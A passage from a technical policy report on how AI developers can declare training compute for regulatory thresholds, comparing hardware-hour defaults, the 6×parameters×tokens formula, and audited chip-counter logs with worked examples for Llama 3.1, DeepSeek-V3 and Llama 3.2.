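Most training runs use more than one number format. When the other operations are only minor 32-bit ones, Erben and colleagues advise looking at the matrix multiplications, which make up nearly all of the arithmetic. They consider it harder to handle several models sharing a GPU, for example one training in 16-bit and another generating text in 8-bit. They recommend the peak throughput of the smallest number format as a conservative baseline in such cases, accepting that it may overstate the total.

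The same advice would suit any default declaration in which the developer cannot separate the formats. How much it overstates can be worked out. Suppose a share s of the operations uses 8-bit numbers, at twice the 16-bit speed. The chip then needs only 1 − s/2 of the time that it would need for the same operations in 16-bit, so

maximum total = total at the 16-bit peak ÷ (1 − s/2).

If s is 90%, the maximum is 1.8 times the 16-bit total and the smallest-format rule gives 2 times, which seems close enough for a simple method. The rule is much less accurate with 4-bit numbers. If half of the operations run in 4-bit at four times the 16-bit speed, the true maximum is 1.6 times the 16-bit total, but the rule gives 4 times. A scheme might therefore let declarants use the formula if they can document the share of operations run in each format.

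The rule also penalises developers who get less than the full speedup from a smaller number format. If switching to 8-bit makes a run 1.4 times as fast, the hours fall by 29% but the peak throughput doubles. The declared total therefore rises by 43%, even though the model and the number of operations are the same.

The reviewer needs evidence of the number format used in training, because a bill will not show it. For example, Nvidia's benchmark for Llama 3.1 405B can run in 16-bit or 8-bit after a change to one setting. The training configuration is probably the best record. Without one, the conservative choice is the smallest format the chip supports.

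Published work often omits relevant details. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's documentation for its model database, mentions MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers used one V100 chip for a week. They did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's Tensor Cores, which Epoch AI says could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

### Three published runs

Three models of widely varying sizes have public hardware-hours. The totals below use the H100 SXM's dense peaks of 989 and 1,979 trillion FLOP/s.

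| Run | Hardware-hours | Default total, 16-bit peak | Default total, 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million (H100) | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.788 million (H800) | 9.9 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Model H | 370,000 (H100) | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 |

**Llama 3.1 405B.** The hours come from the model card, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* (2024), which covers three models of different sizes. Its most prominent figure, 39.3 million GPU-hours, is the total for all three, so a careless declarant could enter it for the largest model and get 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The calculation for the right model is

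30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The 16-bit column applies because Meta reported its utilisation against the 16-bit peak. The default total is slightly above the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53. Calculating the same run's compute from parameters and tokens gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold.

The card also lists 7.0 million hardware-hours for Llama 3.1 70B, which gives a default total of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, but an estimate from the model's parameters and training tokens is only about 6 × 10^24, which is below it.

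**DeepSeek-V3.** The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) divides the 2.788 million hours into 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. DeepSeek-AI trained the model on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. It does not give the H800's peak throughput, so the totals in the table assume that it equals the H100's.

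At the 16-bit peak the total is

2.788 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 9.93 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is less than 1% below the EU's threshold. But DeepSeek-AI performed most matrix multiplications in 8-bit and kept 16-bit or 32-bit numbers for a few sensitive parts, such as attention. The 16-bit peak is therefore not a safe upper bound. Under the smallest-format rule the total is 2.0 × 10^25, and the model is clearly above the threshold. (The calculation from active parameters and tokens gives about 3.3 × 10^24.)

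Even at the 16-bit peak, about 21,000 more chip-hours would take the total past 10^25, and the developer's cluster of 2,048 chips could complete that many in about ten hours. The published hours exclude earlier research and experiments, and counting those could be enough to make up the difference.

The pre-training hours may also leave out downtime. DeepSeek-AI reports that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, and at this rate 14.8 trillion tokens take exactly 2.664 million GPU-hours. This suggests that the developer multiplied a typical rate by the amount of data instead of taking the total from a bill. If so, the GPU-hours assigned to the run were probably higher.

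Model H is the European Commission's name for the billion-parameter language model in its guidelines. It is almost certainly Llama 3.2 1B, because its hardware-hours match those in Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*.

Even the Commission's figure of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which assumes 50% utilisation, may be far too high. Meta's model card lists 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion tokens, which imply only about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. Either the chips ran at about 5% of their peak or the hours include work that the calculation from parameters and tokens leaves out, and the hours alone are not enough to tell which.

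### When the total is an upper bound

The default total is an upper bound on the operations performed in the declared hours if H is at least the fastest rate the chip could have reached in any format it used. It is an upper bound on all the counted work only if the declared hours are also complete. Most of the errors described above break one of these conditions. Reading server-hours as chip-hours or forgetting a site makes the hours too low, and halving a dense peak or using the 16-bit figure for an 8-bit run makes H too low.

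Published hours can be incomplete. Meta's card for Llama 3.2 has a separate column for generating logits, the raw outputs of larger models that served as training targets for the smaller ones. This took 86,000 hours, which the card doesn't divide between the 1B and 3B models. Someone who copied only the 370,000 hours listed for the 1B model would miss its share of this work, which could be up to 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP at the 16-bit peak. The European Commission's cumulative rule includes this compute because it comes from running a teacher model. The bound does not cover compute behind inherited weights or purchased outputs, since that compute does not appear in the declarant's hours.

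A chip could also exceed its data-sheet peak in two ways, though both effects are small. The peak assumes a particular clock speed, and a chip that an operator sets to run faster could exceed it if power and cooling allowed. The H100's ordinary cores can also work alongside its Tensor Cores, and their 32-bit peak of 67 trillion FLOP/s could in theory add about 7% to the 16-bit peak. This hardly matters in practice, because Erben and colleagues don't count the minor operations that such cores perform, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. A chip that actually ran at 40% of its peak would fall short of that peak by far more than either effect could add.

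Rounding peak throughput is the more realistic worry for an upper bound, because an error in the table affects everyone who uses it. In an example with A100s, the European Commission assumed a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s, when the correct figure is 312 trillion. This was harmless in a rough estimate that also assumed 50% utilisation, but a table of conservative defaults should round peaks up.

### Keeping the chip table current

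The Commission's guidelines contain no list of chips, so providers look up the peaks themselves, and the figures depend on which version of a data sheet they use. Nvidia (2024) lists the H100 SXM's sparse 16-bit peak as 2,000 trillion FLOP/s, as does a Chinese-language data sheet on Nvidia's site, while other versions list 1,979. Halving the rounded figure gives a dense peak of 1,000, which puts DeepSeek-V3's 16-bit total at 1.004 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold. The 1% difference between Nvidia's data sheets could therefore decide whether a developer has to notify the Commission.

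The H100 NVL is a worse case. Nvidia (2023) lists a sparse 16-bit peak of 3,958 trillion FLOP/s and 188 GB of memory for a linked pair of cards. Another version lists 1,671 trillion FLOP/s for what appears to be a single card. A developer who multiplied the larger figure by a count of individual cards would overstate its total compute by a factor of 2.4. Nvidia's marketing pages are no better as a source, since the "one petaflop" they advertise for the H100 at TF32 is rounded and assumes sparsity.

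An official table would remove most of these disputes. Each entry would need the exact chip version, the number format, the dense peak throughput for one physical unit, and a date. Declarations would include the edition of the table used, so reviewers could recalculate old totals after a correction.

In the EU, the AI Office would be the natural publisher of the table of peak throughputs because it already supervises the providers. It should probably keep the table separate from the guidelines, because new chips arrive too often for updates to wait until the guidelines are reviewed. The Commission has set no fixed schedule for those reviews and plans to hold them whenever practical experience or technology makes them necessary. An authority could start from Epoch AI's public tool for looking up peaks by chip and number format, but it would have to check the entries itself before attaching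 legal duties to them.

Chip makers have to supply the peak throughput figures. They currently benefit from advertising high peaks, so declarations tend to overstate compute rather than understate it. Once customers want low declared totals, a maker might prefer to publish a lower figure. The publisher of the table could guard against this by running large matrix multiplications on each new chip, since any measured speed above the listed peak would show that the listing is too low.

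Some companies also design chips for their own use, and a new chip may be in use before the table includes it. The declarant could then submit the design figures to the reviewer in confidence. Until the reviewer accepts them, the default could be the highest peak throughput in the table for the same number format, plus a margin if the new chip is likely to be faster.

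## Calculating operations from the model and its training data

The calculated method needs no chip data, so idle hours, number formats and misread data sheets do not affect it. For a language model that uses every parameter to process every token, the formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Epoch AI prefers this kind of count for its own database whenever it has enough information, because a hardware-based estimate usually requires a guess about utilisation.

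### Where the factor of six comes from

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. As a token passes through the model, the chip multiplies each parameter by an input value and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so the forward pass takes 2P operations per token.

The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide How To Scale Your Model, derives this from the fact that every matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two of the same size in the backward pass. One calculates how the model's error would change with each parameter in the matrix, and the other how it would change with the matrix's inputs. The previous layer needs the second result for its own calculation. Each multiplication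 takes two operations per parameter for each token, so the backward pass takes 4P operations per token and the whole step takes 6P.

D counts a token every time the model trains on it. In one of the European Commission's examples, the developer trained Model G, which has 2.6 billion parameters, with 164 passes over 61 billion tokens. D is therefore about 10 trillion, and the total is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A declarant who entered the size of the dataset as D would get 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about a hundredth of the 10^23 criterion.

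The factor of six is an approximation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, gives a typical range of 5 to 8 and adopts 6 as a "conservative baseline". The conservative choice for a compute declaration would be 8.

Very small models can fall below six FLOP per parameter per token because some of their parameters aren't used in arithmetic. In Epoch AI's example, the original transformer of 2017, about 62 million of the 213 million parameters were in tables where the model looks up each word, which takes no multiplication. Counting layer by layer gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP, while the short formula gives about 9.6 × 10^18. In large models, these tables hold a tiny share of the parameters.

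### Mixture-of-experts models and long texts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so P should include only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the correct total is

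6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Entering all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 operations, which is 18 times too high. It is also three times what the chips could have done in the published hours even at their 8-bit peak, so a reviewer with the default total would notice the mistake.

The formula also leaves out part of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the text. These comparisons involve no parameters, and their number per token grows with the length of the text. For a typical design, How To Scale Your Model gives the extra arithmetic as a fraction of the rest:

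extra share = text length ÷ (8 × width),

where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. At a width of 8,000, the comparisons take as much arithmetic as everything else once texts reach 64,000 tokens.

Erben and colleagues checked the effect on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000. The short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more. For this mix and a model 16,384 numbers wide, the rule of thumb would give about 11%, partly because it includes comparisons with later tokens, which a language model doesn't use. The counting rule should state whether to include these comparisons, since some software calculates them and then discards the results.

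The European Commission limits the short formula to "large" dense models, but its test for this seems to contain a mistake. A footnote defines a model as large if its number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. For an input of 131,000 tokens, that is about 11,000 parameters, far fewer than any modern language model has. The Commission probably meant the model's width, which would make the test sensible. A model with a width of 2,048 would then correctly fail the test at 131,000 tokens, because attention would take most of the arithmetic.

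Erben and colleagues suggest one correction that a declaration should not adopt. They say the factor could fall from 6 to as little as 0.16 for BitNet, a design with one-bit parameters, which they calculated by dividing 6 by BitNet's energy saving per operation. But using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations, and their own guidance counts all operations equally at any precision.

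### Frozen layers

Developers who adapt an existing model often freeze some of its parameters, meaning that they leave them unchanged. The chip then skips the calculation of how to adjust those parameters, but it usually still has to pass the error back through them to reach the trainable ones. A frozen parameter therefore takes four operations per token instead of six, and the formula becomes

C ≈ (4 × all parameters + 2 × trainable parameters) × D.

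LoRA, a popular method that freezes the whole original model and trains a small set of added parameters, is close to this formula's minimum. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* puts its compute at about 67% of full fine-tuning, as expected from four operations instead of six. If the frozen part comes before everything trainable, as with a fixed image encoder that feeds a language model, no error has to pass back through it, so that part takes only two operations.

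### Text generated during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates many responses, the developer's software scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or 2P operations, and training on it takes the usual 6P. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) therefore uses 8P for each generated token, compared with 6P for each pre-training token.

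Many developers also run a frozen copy of the model over each response to keep the new version from drifting too far from the old one, which adds another 2P. *sGPO* (2026) gets a total of 10P per token, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up the same three steps.

Both figures assume that the developer trains on everything the model writes, which may be far from true. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes an experiment with an 8.19-billion-parameter agent in which the training software dropped every group of responses that had all received the same reward, because such a group gives no indication of what to improve. Generation took 89% of the operations and training took 11%. At two operations per parameter for each token in generation and six for each token in training, this means the model processed about 24 tokens during generation for every token it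 trained on. A declarant who applied 8P to the trained tokens alone would report about a seventh of the true total, so the declaration needs separate counts of generated and trained tokens.

One example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI made by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of DeepSeek-V3. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, the training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, for a total of 5.3 million responses. The table assumes that the average response had 10,000 tokens, that DeepSeek-AI trained on all the responses, and that a frozen copy of the model also processed each one. The last column shows a hypothetical run with a hundred times as much reinforcement learning. Totals are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

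| Stage | Operations per active parameter per token | R1-Zero | With 100 times the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 14.8 trillion tokens | 6 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Generating responses | 2 | 0.004 | 0.39 |
| Running the frozen copy | 2 | 0.004 | 0.39 |
| Training on the responses | 6 | 0.012 | 1.18 |
| **Total** | | **3.31** | **5.26** |

On these assumptions, reinforcement learning was only 0.6% of R1-Zero's total. By contrast, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training used about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, the released model. R1 went through other stages as well, but R1-Zero's run could not have come close to that share, because its responses would have had to average over 400,000 tokens, more than three times the longest text the model can handle. The estimate may be too high, and a published token count would make it much easier to check.

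Generation also widens the gap between the calculated and default totals. The model generates one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time waiting for data from memory. *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026), a paper on training a model for robots, notes that reinforcement learning took a larger share of the hours than of the operations for this reason. The default method counts those slow hours like any others, so it overstates compute more for a project with a lot of reinforcement learning than for an ordinary pre-training run.

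### How far the default totals exceed the calculated ones

The table below applies the short formula to models with published hardware-hours and compares the results with their default totals at the 16-bit peak.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Calculated total | Default total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.9 |
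| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 9.9 × 10^24 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21 billion | up to 9 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (Model H) | 1.23 billion | up to 9 trillion | 6.6 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 20 |

The two large models have very similar ratios. A ratio of 3 corresponds to a utilisation of about 33%, within the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs. Calculated with the 8-bit peak, the ratio for DeepSeek-V3 doubles to 6.

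The ratios for the two small models are harder to explain. The 1B model's ratio of 20 corresponds to the utilisation of about 5% noted above, which is hard to believe because Meta achieved about 35% on the far more complicated 405B run.

The 3B model suggests an explanation. It has 2.6 times as many parameters as the 1B model, but Meta lists only 24% more hours for it (460,000 against 370,000). If the hours consist of a fixed part plus a part that grows with model size, and both models trained on 9 trillion tokens, then each additional billion parameters took about 45,000 hours. That implies a utilisation of 33%, which is normal, and leaves about 314,000 hours per model that did not depend on its size. This is weak evidence, because it rests on only two models and a straight line fits any two points.

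The teacher models could account for some of those hours. Meta cut both small models down from Llama 3.1 8B, as *Llama Herd Expands* reports, and used the 8B and 70B models as their teachers. Running both teachers over 9 trillion tokens would take

2 × 78 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

H100s could do at most 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP in the 86,000 hours that Meta lists separately for this work, even at their 8-bit peak, so either the teachers processed only part of the data or some of their work is in the training hours. Loading stored teacher outputs could also have left the chips idle. At a text length of 8,192 tokens, attention would add at most half to the 1B model's calculated total, which is too little to explain the hours. Meta does not explain them, so the cause remains a guess.

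The gap matters because Model H is one of the eight examples behind the 10^23 FLOP criterion for general-purpose models. The Commission's estimate is well above that criterion, but the short formula's result is below it. Neither figure includes the original training of Llama 3.1 8B, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP if it used the roughly 15 trillion tokens that *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, another chapter of How To Scale Your Model, gives for the Llama 3 models.

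### Reporting both figures

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough to apply both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The hardware-based estimates here account for utilisation, so the factor of 1.4 is not comparable to the ratio of 3 in the table above. The sample may also make the methods look more reliable than they are, since developers who disclose that much probably keep good records.

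Their proposal is that developers report both estimates and that regulators compare the geometric mean with the threshold. If the lower estimate is a and the higher is 1.4a, the result is

√(a × 1.4a) ≈ 1.18a,

so the declared figure is within about 20% of each estimate. An annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean instead, apparently by oversight. This hardly matters when the estimates are close, as the harmonic mean here would be 1.17a. For Model H's calculated and default totals, however, the geometric mean is 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP and the harmonic mean 1.3 × 10^23.

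Reporting both the calculated total and the default total is a good idea, but averaging them would not suit a tiered scheme. The default total is deliberately high because it assumes 100% utilisation. For Llama 3.1 405B, the average is 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which overstates the compute by about 70% and is no longer an upper bound. It would be better to declare the calculated total and use the default total as its upper limit.

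### Tolerances of 5%, 20% and 30%

Three documents allow some inaccuracy, but they do not allow the same kind.

The Frontier Model Forum's 5% limit applies to simplifications within the calculation. A developer may ignore small operations such as adding biases, normalising layers or choosing between experts, as long as the ignored operations together change the total by less than 5%. Leaving out attention in Llama 3.1 405B would exceed this limit.

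Erben and colleagues arrived at their 20% limit on the work a developer may leave out of detailed tracking by rounding up the 18% in the calculation above. This is a weak justification, because the 18% is a disagreement between two estimates, which can go in either direction, while leaving out work always makes the total too low. A developer that omitted the full 20% would have used 25% more compute than it declared. The regulator could still ask the developer to add particular techniques back.

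The European Commission's 30% margin covers all sources of error in the final figure. It is a share of the reported estimate, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. A conservative version of the calculated method could require declarants to add their margin to the estimate before comparing it with the threshold. With a 30% margin, a best estimate above 7.7 × 10^24 would then count as crossing the threshold.

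### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer using the short formula needs the number of active parameters and the number of tokens processed for each phase of training. The parameter count is easier to confirm, since anyone with access to the finished model can count its parameters and read from its configuration how many experts each token uses. The reviewer cannot determine the token count from the finished model and depends on the developer's training records, including how often the developer repeated each dataset and how much generated text it discarded.

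The corrections require more information, and Erben and colleagues list diagrams of how data flow through each phase, a detailed description of the model's architecture, and statistics on text lengths. Ideally the developer would also supply a formula for each phase and link every term to a document. Existing software can work out much of the detail by counting the operations in one pass through a given model.

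Developers are reluctant to share this information. Erben and colleagues note that developers may regard architecture and dataset size as proprietary, and that utilisation rates are usually less sensitive. The information is sensitive because the two numbers in the formula reveal how a company divided its budget between a larger model and more data, and a breakdown by phase reveals how much it relies on reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues know of no developer of reasoning models other than DeepSeek that has shared such detailed information. Partly for this reason, they recommend hardware-based measurement as the main method for regulators, although they want both figures.

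However, a developer can use the calculated method without publishing any of this. The AI Act already requires providers to document the design of the model and its training process, and the compute used, and to give the AI Office relevant information on request. A reviewer with similar powers could check the calculation in confidence and publish only the total.

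## Reporting measured operations from audited logs

Under the measured method (tier 3), the developer calculates total operations from logs of the actual run, and an independent party audits those logs. Ordinary logs rarely contain the number the developer has to declare. Chips record how busy they were, training software records how many tokens the model processed, and power meters record energy. The developer has to convert these records into a number of operations and subtract any that the counting rule excludes.

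The last step matters because chips do more arithmetic than the model's design requires. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) separates model FLOPs, which depend only on the model, from hardware FLOPs, which include extra work such as recomputed activations. Dividing each by the FLOPs the chips could have done at peak throughput gives model utilisation and hardware utilisation. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude recomputation, so their rules call for the model figure.

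| Source | What it records | What the declarant must convert | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software counter | Sizes of the matrices in a training step | Operations per step × number of steps, for all chips | Padding added by the chip, any job that ran without the counter |
| Training log | Steps, tokens, restarts | Tokens × operations per token | Other models that ran alongside, mistakes in the formula |
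| Scheduler log | Jobs, chips, start and end times | Hours × peak × utilisation from another source | How hard the chips worked |
| Chip activity counters | Share of cycles in which the matrix units were active | Activity × clock speed ratio × peak × time | Which model or task the work belonged to |
| Power meter | Energy used | Energy ÷ energy per operation, after calibration | The difference between doing arithmetic and moving data |
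| Cloud provider's records | Chip-hours, sometimes also chip activity | As for scheduler logs or activity counters | Chips elsewhere, the purpose of the work |

### Counting in software

A software counter records the size of each matrix multiplication as the program runs. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2 × m × k × n operations on any chip. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, includes such a counter. If every chip holds a full copy of the model and does the same amount of work, the developer can count one chip's operations for one step and multiply by the number of chips and steps.

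Many frameworks instead apply a formula based on the model's design to the tokens in the training log, and the formula can be wrong. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared the utilisation reported by Nvidia's training software with the chips' counters. For one mixture-of-experts model on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54% and the counters 26%. The formula assumed that the experts worked on representations 2,048 numbers wide, but the model first shrank them to 512. The corrected formula gave 18%, so a declaration based on the original formula would have been about three times too high.

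Some systems log the number of operations directly. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, gets the model's operation count from the logs of Google's TPU chips, but has to estimate it from the model's design when it reads PyTorch logs from GPUs. The TPU count covers all the chips in the run, so a declarant must not multiply it by the number of chips.

Utilisation also depends on the period over which a developer averages it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady running but 18% once the average includes the slow warm-up after restarts. Applying 21% to the whole run's hours would overstate total operations by a sixth. Even the 18% leaves out any time between steps. Developers can avoid this problem by adding up the operations of each completed step. The log should also mark steps repeated after a crash, so a reviewer can include or exclude them as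 the rules require.

### Reading the chip's own counters

The most useful reading is the fraction of cycles in which a chip's Tensor Cores were active, averaged over an interval, as defined in *Profiling*, Nvidia's documentation for part of its monitoring software. Other readings are much further from a count of operations. One treats a processor as active even while it waits for memory. The common "GPU utilisation" figure shows only the share of time in which any program was running. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) found that this figure was 40–55% on Nvidia chips training on one text at a time, although the chips reached only about 1% of peak throughput. On an AMD chip it was always 100%.

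Pedersen and colleagues convert Tensor Core activity into utilisation by correcting for clock speed, since a chip that slows down to limit heat or power does fewer operations per second. Multiplying by peak throughput and time then gives

operations ≈ activity × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed) × peak throughput × time.

A test in Nvidia's documentation shows why the correction is needed. An A100 at 93% activity reached about 253 trillion FLOP/s, but 93% of its peak would be 290 trillion. Calculating operations from activity alone would have overstated them by 15%, probably in large part because the chip was running below its maximum clock speed.

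Suppose 1,000 H100s train for 30 days with an average activity of 40% and a steady clock speed of 1,500 MHz. The Tensor Cores' maximum is 1,830 MHz, so hardware utilisation is 0.40 × 1,500 / 1,830 ≈ 33%, and the total is

0.328 × 989 × 10^12 × 1,000 × 2,592,000 ≈ 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The default method would give 2.6 × 10^24. The rest of the H100 can run at up to 1,980 MHz, and a declarant who divided by that figure would get a total 8% too low. A chip table with official peaks could also list the right maximum clock speeds.

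The counter does not distinguish between number formats, so the declarant has to supply the right peak. For runs that mix formats, Pedersen and colleagues use a harmonic mean weighted by the operations in each format, which is equivalent to the default method's formula for mixed runs. If half of the operations were in 16-bit and half in 8-bit, a simple average of the peaks would overstate the total by an eighth. With the harmonic mean, the counters and the software agreed to within one percentage point on average over 711 hours of training on 6,144 GPUs.

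The two methods agreed less closely on ordinary jobs. Across 608 production training jobs, both gave an average utilisation of about 25%, but the typical gap for a single job was 6 percentage points. The gap was below 5 points in every group of jobs with 768 or more GPUs, but about 12 points for jobs with 16 GPUs, or half of the reported utilisation. Pedersen and colleagues trace the largest gaps to mistakes in the software's formulas. Their explanation is convincing for the cases they investigated, but after they removed the 82 affected jobs, one in six of the others still had a gap of more than 10 points. For a small run, neither figure seems reliable enough to accept without the other.

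Detailed profilers count the instructions a chip carries out, but these counts also have to be converted to operations. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of AI on small devices, multiplies the count of tensor instructions by 2,048 on one generation of Nvidia chips. These profilers also slow the program down, so they are better suited to short checks than to logging a whole run.

### When the meter shows more than the rules count

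If the developer recomputes all activations, the second forward pass raises the operation count from the usual six per parameter per token to eight. Hardware utilisation is then a third higher than model utilisation, for example 40% when model utilisation is 30%.

The table shows a hypothetical run under the European Commission's rules. Totals are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Work | Operations per parameter per token | Total |
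|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 2 | 3.0 |
| Backward pass | 4 | 6.0 |
| **Counted by the rules** | **6** | **9.0** |
| Recomputed forward pass | 2 | 3.0 |
| Padding, at 3% of the above | | 0.4 |
| **Shown by the meter** | | **12.4** |

The counted total is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while the meter reading is well above it. Chips process matrices in tiles of fixed size and pad incomplete tiles with zeros. Pedersen and colleagues found that this padding added 2–3% on average for large, well-aligned matrices and up to 9% in the worst case.

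The engineers' best example of recomputation comes from a model for generating images and videos, trained on 256 GPUs. The software reported 26% utilisation, while the counters showed 34%. When the engineers added the recomputed forward pass to the software's formula, the software's result rose to 33%.

The right deduction depends on how much the developer recomputes. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* describes a method that recomputes only selected activations. For a model with a trillion parameters, it reached 56.3% model utilisation and 57.0% hardware utilisation. Deducting a standard 25% from the operations measured in that case would make the declared total far too low. A deduction should therefore require evidence of the recomputation setting used, such as the training configuration and a software count of the operations in one training step with and without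 recomputation.

A developer that does not want to show this evidence could declare the raw reading. That figure would overstate the counted operations but still be far below the default total, which is 2.5 times the reading at a hardware utilisation of 40%.

### What cloud providers can count

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, use "compute accounting" for estimates of how much compute a customer has used on a provider's cluster. These estimates can be theoretical, working like the European Commission's hardware-based formula with an assumed utilisation, or empirical, using measurements such as the activity of the chips' cores.

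Providers already have most of the records. Their billing data lists chip types and hours, which customers can hardly alter. They also collect the cluster's power consumption and network traffic to keep it running well, and some collect core and memory activity on each machine. Providers do not normally inspect a customer's code or data, so they cannot tell which operations a counting rule would exclude.

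Heim and colleagues therefore treat both kinds of estimate as upper bounds on a single training run. Theoretical estimates are also sensitive to their inputs. According to the paper, a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. If the calculation uses the H100's dense 16-bit peak, about 38,000 would be enough at the same utilisation.

These records are valuable for the measured method because the declarant doesn't write them. A cloud provider could confirm the chip-hours and supply the activity readings, while the developer supplies the training log. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which makes it hard for the EU to compel providers to share data. They suggest that developers could instead voluntarily request the data from their provider as proof of compliance. The provider's records are weaker evidence when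 it belongs to the same company as the developer or works closely with it.

### A minimum log

Erben and colleagues consider three records essential: utilisation logs for the whole training period, model utilisation, and the chips' peak throughput in the number format used. Any other phase that could take significant compute needs the same records. A log must contain somewhat more than these records if an auditor is to reconcile it with other evidence, and the table lists one possible minimum.

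| Record | When to write it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Once, then at every change | Identifier and exact version of each chip, its site, dates in service |
| Jobs | At the start and end of each job | Chips assigned, purpose, whether the job is inside the counting boundary |
| Training | Every step, with hourly totals | Tokens, operations per step, number formats, recomputation setting, restarts |
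| Chip activity | At least every 30 seconds | Tensor Core activity and clock speed |
| Gaps | Whenever a record is missing | Chips affected, start, end, cause |

Existing monitoring systems work similarly. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* describes an agent that records a machine's identity once, or when it changes, and separately collects readings at regular intervals.

The 30-second limit exists because Nvidia's counter for Tensor Core activity averages over at most 30 seconds, so less frequent readings leave part of the run unobserved. Each clock speed reading, however, captures only a single moment. Pedersen and colleagues tested the effect of this on a chip doing steady work for 50 minutes and found that readings every 30 seconds caused an error of no more than about 0.2 percentage points in average utilisation.

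At that rate, 16,384 chips would produce about 2.5 billion readings of each kind over the 54 days of Meta's Llama 3.1 run described earlier. Hourly totals for the whole job would take 1,296 rows and contain the aggregated figures, including average utilisation, that Erben and colleagues would accept for very large clusters. The developer could submit these rows and keep the raw readings until the audit is over.

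Missing readings can look like idle time. Nvidia's software returns blanks while an engineer pauses it to use another profiling tool, and the pause affects every GPU that the monitoring process covers. It can also return zeros when someone requests too many kinds of reading too often. Counting either as zero activity makes the total too low. The log should mark these periods as gaps, and the rules could require the default method for those hours.

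Reading the counters requires administrator rights. A team on a rented or university cluster may therefore depend on the operator to read them, which makes metering harder for small developers.

### The audit

An auditor with access to these records could proceed as follows.

1. **Check the inventory** against purchase records or the cloud provider's bills, and inspect some of the chips on site.
2. **Account for every chip-hour** in the period, including those outside the counting boundary.
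3. **Recalculate the total** from the hourly rows, using the official peak for each chip and number format.
4. **Compare the training log with the chip counters.** After corrections for recomputation and padding, the two totals should be close, and the developer should explain any large difference.
5. **Draw a random sample** of hours and chips after the run has ended, and compare the raw readings with the hourly rows.

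The second step might look like this for an imaginary cluster of 2,048 H100s over 60 days.

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Jobs inside the counting boundary | 2,600,000 |
| Other jobs | 210,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 110,000 |
| No record | 29,120 |
| **Total available (2,048 × 60 × 24)** | **2,949,120** |

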